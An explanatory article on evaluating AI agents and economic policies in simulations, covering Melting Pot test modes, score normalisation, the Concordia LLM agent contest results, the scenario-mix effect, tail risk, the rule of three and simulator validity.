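- In **resident** mode, the tested agents are the majority and a few strangers join them. This usually checks whether the group's cooperation survives.
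- In **visitor** mode, the tested agents are the minority, and often have to pick up the customs of the majority.
- In **universalisation** mode, copies of a single agent fill every place, which shows what happens if everyone behaves alike.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a berry-growing game that shows why visitor tests need more than one population. Berries of a given colour ripen faster when more patches have that colour, so all sixteen players gain from agreeing on one. Each player gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. In one test, four players who prefer red join twelve who plant green, and the four do best by planting green too. In another, the twelve plant red. An agent that always plants red would score very well in the second test and poorly in the first.

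The main score is the average return of the m tested agents,

(1/m) · Σ Rᵢ, summed over the tested agents only.

A good score on unseen scenarios doesn't show how the background agents fared, so a trader could score well by bankrupting them. Both papers suggest measuring those agents' returns as well.

The tests exposed faults that did not show in the training scores. In two coordination games, Leibo and colleagues compared agents trained for their own reward with agents trained for the group's. For two of the learning algorithms, both kinds did about equally well in training, but the group-reward agents scored closer to random play in the tests. They had only practised cooperating, and defectors exploited them. But in a game about keeping a shared river clean, only group-reward agents learned to do significantly better than random.

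In a chemistry game, one algorithm did well in training and in the other tests but poorly in universalisation mode. Its agents had specialised, and each relied on the others to do the remaining jobs.

Melting Pot 2.0 has over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, but their variety depends on what its designers thought of. The designers trained many of the background agents to behave in specific ways, such as cleaning the river only if others do. Strangers in a real market could behave in ways the designers didn't anticipate.

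### What do 0 and 1 mean?

To compare games with different rewards, both papers rescale the returns:

score = (return − worst agent's return) / (best agent's return − worst agent's return).

Scaling scores relative to other agents can make a failure look like a success. In Coins, a game where two players can cooperate or exploit each other, an agent that acts at random scores very badly. Suppose it gets −400, a selfish agent gets 0, and the best agent tested gets 10. On a scale where the random agent gets 0 and the best agent gets 1, the selfish agent gets 400/410, or 0.98, even if cooperation would have earned a raw score of 100. Agapiou and colleagues report an effect of this kind in Coins, where every algorithm they tested seemed to do well but none had learned to cooperate.

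The top of the scale can be just as misleading. An agent trained directly on the test scenario was supposed to set it, but in more than a dozen scenarios that agent did no better than a random agent. In one cooking test, the random agent did best because it stayed out of its partners' way.

A market test could easily set its baseline too low. If a score of 0 represents a trader that goes bankrupt in the first week, every solvent trader will look impressive. A simple pricing rule would make a better baseline.

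### The Concordia contest

A contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, applied the same design to language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues published the results in December 2025 in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Concordia is a text-based simulation in which agents describe their attempted actions and a "game master" program determines what happens. The organisers labelled each of the contest's five environments in advance with the skills they expected it to require.

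| Environment | Situation | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, following conventions |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub, which may turn out to be closed | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
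| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide whether to strike | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | Negotiation, persuasion |

For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and see how it scored on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final agents from 25 teams on 14 held-out scenarios, which used the same five environments with different times, places, numbers of players and background characters. The contest therefore tested how agents handled new settings and co-players within familiar kinds of game.

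Every team had to use the same model, Gemma 2 9B, and competed on the code around it, such as prompts and memory. Google released the small model in mid-2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do in December 2026, though the contest's lessons about testing are less dated.

The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. In one scenario the average was close to 0.9. Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

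The results by skill are less certain than they look, because there are eight skills and only five environments. Following conventions appears only in Reality Show, and coordination only in Pub Coordination. Agents may have struggled in those environments for reasons other than lacking the skill, such as long conversations or confusing rules.

The overall average is also less precise than Smith and colleagues' standard error of 0.005 implies. If, for example, average scores vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.2, a different set of 14 scenarios of the same kind could easily have moved the overall average by 0.2/√14, or about 0.05.

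Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the unseen ones. Smith and colleagues accept that the low scores may reflect overfitting to the public scenarios rather than a limit on what language models can do. Nobody had trained the model on those scenarios, but people had adjusted their code after seeing daily scores, which seems to have been enough to cause overfitting. Participants also said the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which may also have lowered the scores.

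### The leader that came last

Smith and colleagues ranked agents mainly by Elo rating, because the random settings made raw scores hard to compare. The five best agents and the baseline then played a final round among themselves.

| Agent | Elo on held-out scenarios | Elo in the final |
|---|---|---|
| megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
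| loss_aversion | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

The leader on the held-out scenarios came last in the final. It had led cgcal, the eventual winner, by only 24 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 53 per cent against cgcal. In the final, cgcal was 128 points ahead of it, which corresponds to an expected score of 68 per cent for cgcal.

Elo can be unstable when agents are this close, so the organisers also tried other ranking methods. On the held-out scenarios, cgcal ranked anywhere from second to thirteenth depending on the method. In the final, every method gave the same top three, although three voting methods placed megamind fourth instead of last. The winner's lead over the other finalists is therefore fairly secure, but calling it "the best agent" without saying which agents it was compared with would be too strong.

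### The mix of scenarios sets the headline figure

The mix of scenarios affects a policy's average score and can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose policy A scores 0.9 in mild scenarios and 0.2 in extreme ones, while the more cautious policy B scores 0.8 and 0.6. Policy A has the higher average only if more than 80% of the scenarios are mild.

| Extreme share of the test | Policy A | Policy B |
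|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.865 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Both policies stay the same in every row, but A looks better below 20 per cent and B above it. Whoever chooses the mix can therefore determine which policy wins, perhaps without meaning to. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking of algorithms depends on how much each scenario counts. In the 2022 release, the algorithm previously ranked third moved up to first. Agapiou and colleagues attribute this mainly to an improvement in the algorithm itself, but they list harder new scenarios as one possible reason another algorithm slipped.

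Reporting a separate score for each region of scenarios solves much of this problem. A regulator who expects one month in ten to be extreme can then calculate an average score of 0.83 for A and 0.78 for B without running more simulations. The designers should fix the regions before they see the results, because otherwise they could choose boundaries that isolate the failures.

Each region also needs enough scenarios for a precise average. If 5% of the scenarios in a test of 200 are extreme, there are only ten of them. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard error of about 0.09. Testing 100 ordinary and 100 extreme scenarios reduces that error to 0.03, and the designers can still weight the two averages 95 to 5 to match the original mix.

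### The worst case and the worst tail

A region's average can hide very poor results in individual scenarios, so the lowest score is worth reporting too. But the lowest score depends heavily on one scenario and often on luck. If a policy's true score is 0.7 in each of 100 scenarios, and chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest result will typically be about 0.45. Rerunning the worst few scenarios with new seeds shows how much of the shortfall is not due to chance.

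The average of the worst tail, such as the worst 5 per cent of scenarios, is steadier. Here are the five lowest scores of two policies in 100 scenarios:

| Policy | Five lowest scores | Worst case | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.00, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

D has the better worst case but does badly far more often. C is probably the better choice if a score of zero means that one firm closes, but if it means that the whole market collapses, C's single zero may matter more than everything else in the table. The tail average also depends on the mix of scenarios, because adding mild ones changes which scenarios make up the worst 5 per cent.

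### No failures in 300 scenarios

Suppose a policy goes through 300 held-out scenarios without a single failure. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If it fails in a share f of scenarios, the chance of passing n independent draws is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

The chance that a policy passes all n scenarios in a test drops to 5 per cent when its failure rate f is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a policy passes all 300 scenarios in a test, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 per cent, because a policy with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 scenarios.

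The limit applies only to the distribution that the scenarios came from. For example, a policy might never fail in mild scenarios but fail in 20 per cent of extreme ones. If 95 per cent of the test scenarios are mild and 5 per cent are extreme, it fails in 1 per cent overall and has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300. If half the scenarios are extreme when the policy is in use, it will fail in 10 per cent overall.

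The draws also have to be independent, so new seeds of one scenario don't count as new draws. If the 300 scenarios are 30 market designs with ten small variations of each, it is safest to treat them as 30 draws, which raises the limit to about 10 per cent.

A good score is even weaker evidence if the team tested many policies and picked the best. If a team tries 20 policies on the same 300 scenarios, and each policy has a true failure rate of 1 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one policy passes all 300. The team would then need fresh scenarios to check the policy it picked.

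Even a correct limit on a policy's failure rate offers little assurance if somebody wants the policy to fail. The limit applies only when scenarios are drawn at random, and a rival who discovers which ones break a trading agent will choose those deliberately.

### What every scenario has in common

Varying the scenarios does not test an assumption that they all share. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) used the AI Economist to design a response to COVID-19. In their simulation, 51 state-level governments decided how strict to make their restrictions, and a federal government decided how much to pay citizens. The learned policies raised federal welfare by 4.7 per cent over the policies governments had actually used.

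To check that this wasn't a quirk of the simulation, the team varied how strongly restrictions raised unemployment and how strongly they slowed infection. The learned policies kept their lead for most values and lost it only when the changes were large. This is good evidence that small errors in those two parameters don't matter much.

But every run assumed a single variant of the virus, full protection from vaccines and no reinfection. The comparison ended in April 2021, shortly before the Delta variant spread through the United States. Testing more values of the same two parameters would not have shown how the policies perform against a second variant.

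The reward was another shared assumption. The team defined welfare as

α · health + (1 − α) · economy,

and chose α so that the policies governments had really followed would look as good as possible. With that choice, the learned federal policy paid out about $35 billion, compared with $630 billion in reality. When the team made the federal government care four times as much about health relative to the economy, it paid out $4.4 trillion. Both policies were good answers to the question they were trained on. Testing them in more epidemics can't tell us which value of α is right.

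The learned state policies were simple enough to read, and reading them showed that they depended partly on time, with restrictions relaxing as it passed, regardless of infections. The welfare scores did not reveal this. Trott and colleagues suggest that designers might limit such a dependence. Reading a policy, when it is readable, is a useful addition to any held-out test.

Some shared assumptions are easy to overlook, such as the order in which agents act. Axtell and Farmer, in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, point out that this order can change a model's results. In some models every agent acts once per period. In others the program picks agents at random, so one may act twice while another misses its turn. There is almost no data on which version is more realistic. Designers could also vary the order of play.

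The number of agents can matter in the same way. In a simulation of 10,000 workers, the largest firm might employ 100 people, but with a million workers it might employ 10,000. A policy that has only been run with small firms has not been tested with a dominant one.

### Does the simulator match the market?

A simulator can reproduce real price movements for the wrong reasons. Suppose prices crash in one model because traders copy each other, and in another because traders have to sell to repay loans. Both models might fit the same price history. A 15-minute trading halt could calm the first market, but traders in the second would still have loans to repay when trading resumed.

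Modellers have long known about this problem. One remedy is to require a model to match several patterns at once, such as prices, the sizes of trades and the behaviour of individual traders. In a critical review of 74 recent studies, *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) argue that language models make the problem worse. Modellers can inspect the rules that an ordinary simulated trader follows, but they can't easily inspect those encoded in a language model's weights. A language model can also give a fluent reason for a senseless decision.

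They also warn about what they call "formal ledger camouflage", in which a simulated market may look rigorous because it accounts for every cent correctly, even though the traders' bids make no economic sense. To check for this, they propose replacing the language models with a very simple rule fitted to the same data. If the overall results stay the same, the language models add nothing to the explanation of those results.

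Another of their concerns bears directly on tests with new co-players. Agents with different written personalities may drift towards the same average behaviour. They propose tracking this with

1 − (variance now / variance at the start).

If the variance of the agents' asking prices falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. A test with 20 new personalities might then contain only a few distinct co-players. This index is a proposal, and the review doesn't calculate it for any simulation.

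Defenders of simulation have several replies. Axtell and Farmer stress that models differ in how closely they match reality. Some reproduce only general patterns, such as calm and turbulent periods in share prices, others match aggregate figures, and the most realistic match data on individuals. Conventional economic models also make unrealistic assumptions, often just to keep the mathematics manageable. Axtell and Farmer also cite practical uses, such as an agent-based model that NASDAQ's managers used to study the switch to decimal share prices before it happened. This shows that practitioners found the model worth consulting, but not that its forecasts were right.

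A more radical reply comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1953 that a model can be useful overall even if it is wrong about individuals. This argument works best when the rules stay the same. Once a regulator changes them, the Lucas critique applies, because people may change their behavior in response.

In *ABIDES-Economist*, Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that fitting such a simulator to real data is hard, but argue that one can check it against well-established regularities, such as people buying less when prices rise. They took many of their settings from the economics literature and found that their learning agents behaved as one would intuitively expect. This is a reasonable first check, since a simulator that fails it is probably broken. But passing it is weak evidence, because the simulator's designers may have built the same intuitions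 into it.

Forecasting is a harder test. Trott and colleagues fitted their simulator to data from 2020 and compared its results with what happened in early 2021. Under the policies that governments followed, simulated deaths and unemployment stayed fairly close to the real figures. The learned policies can't be checked this way because nobody tried them. This limitation is common, since simulators are usually most needed for policies that haven't been tried.

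Taillandier and colleagues consider precise forecasts from these simulations unsupported but accept exploratory work under certain conditions. A result should hold across seeds, prompt wordings and models, and it should lead to a prediction that someone can test outside the simulation.

Some of their criticism also applies less to markets of AI agents, because it mostly concerns language models that stand in for people. If the real traders will be language models, designers can simulate them using the same models, prompts and tools. The designers still have to model the human customers, and the simulation will be out of date as soon as a developer releases a new model.

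### Which test supports which claim?

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds of one scenario | The result there was not luck | Every other scenario |
| New values inside the trained range | The policy handles the same kind of economy with different numbers | Proxy goals that only fail outside the range |
| Values outside the range | It copes at the values tested | Values further out |
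| New combinations | It copes when those conditions occur together | Combinations nobody tried |
| New rules | It can adjust to rules of that kind | Other kinds of rule |
| New co-players, resident mode | A group of these agents can absorb a few such strangers | Life as a minority |
| New co-players, visitor mode | The agent can fit in with that population | Other populations, and harm to the hosts unless someone measures it |
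| Scores by region | The average for any mix of those regions | Conditions outside all of them |
| Average of the worst tail | How bad the worst tested scenarios are | Rarer and worse ones |
| No failures in 300 independent scenarios | A failure rate below about 1% for that mix | Other mixes, and rivals who look for failures |
| Changes to the simulator's parameters | Moderate errors in those parameters don't matter | Assumptions that stayed fixed |
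| A different reward | How far the policy depends on the goal it was given | Which goal is right |
| Forecasts of real data | The simulator works under the rules of that period | Rules nobody has tried |
| A small pilot in a real market | The policy works there, at that size and with those participants | Larger markets and later participants |
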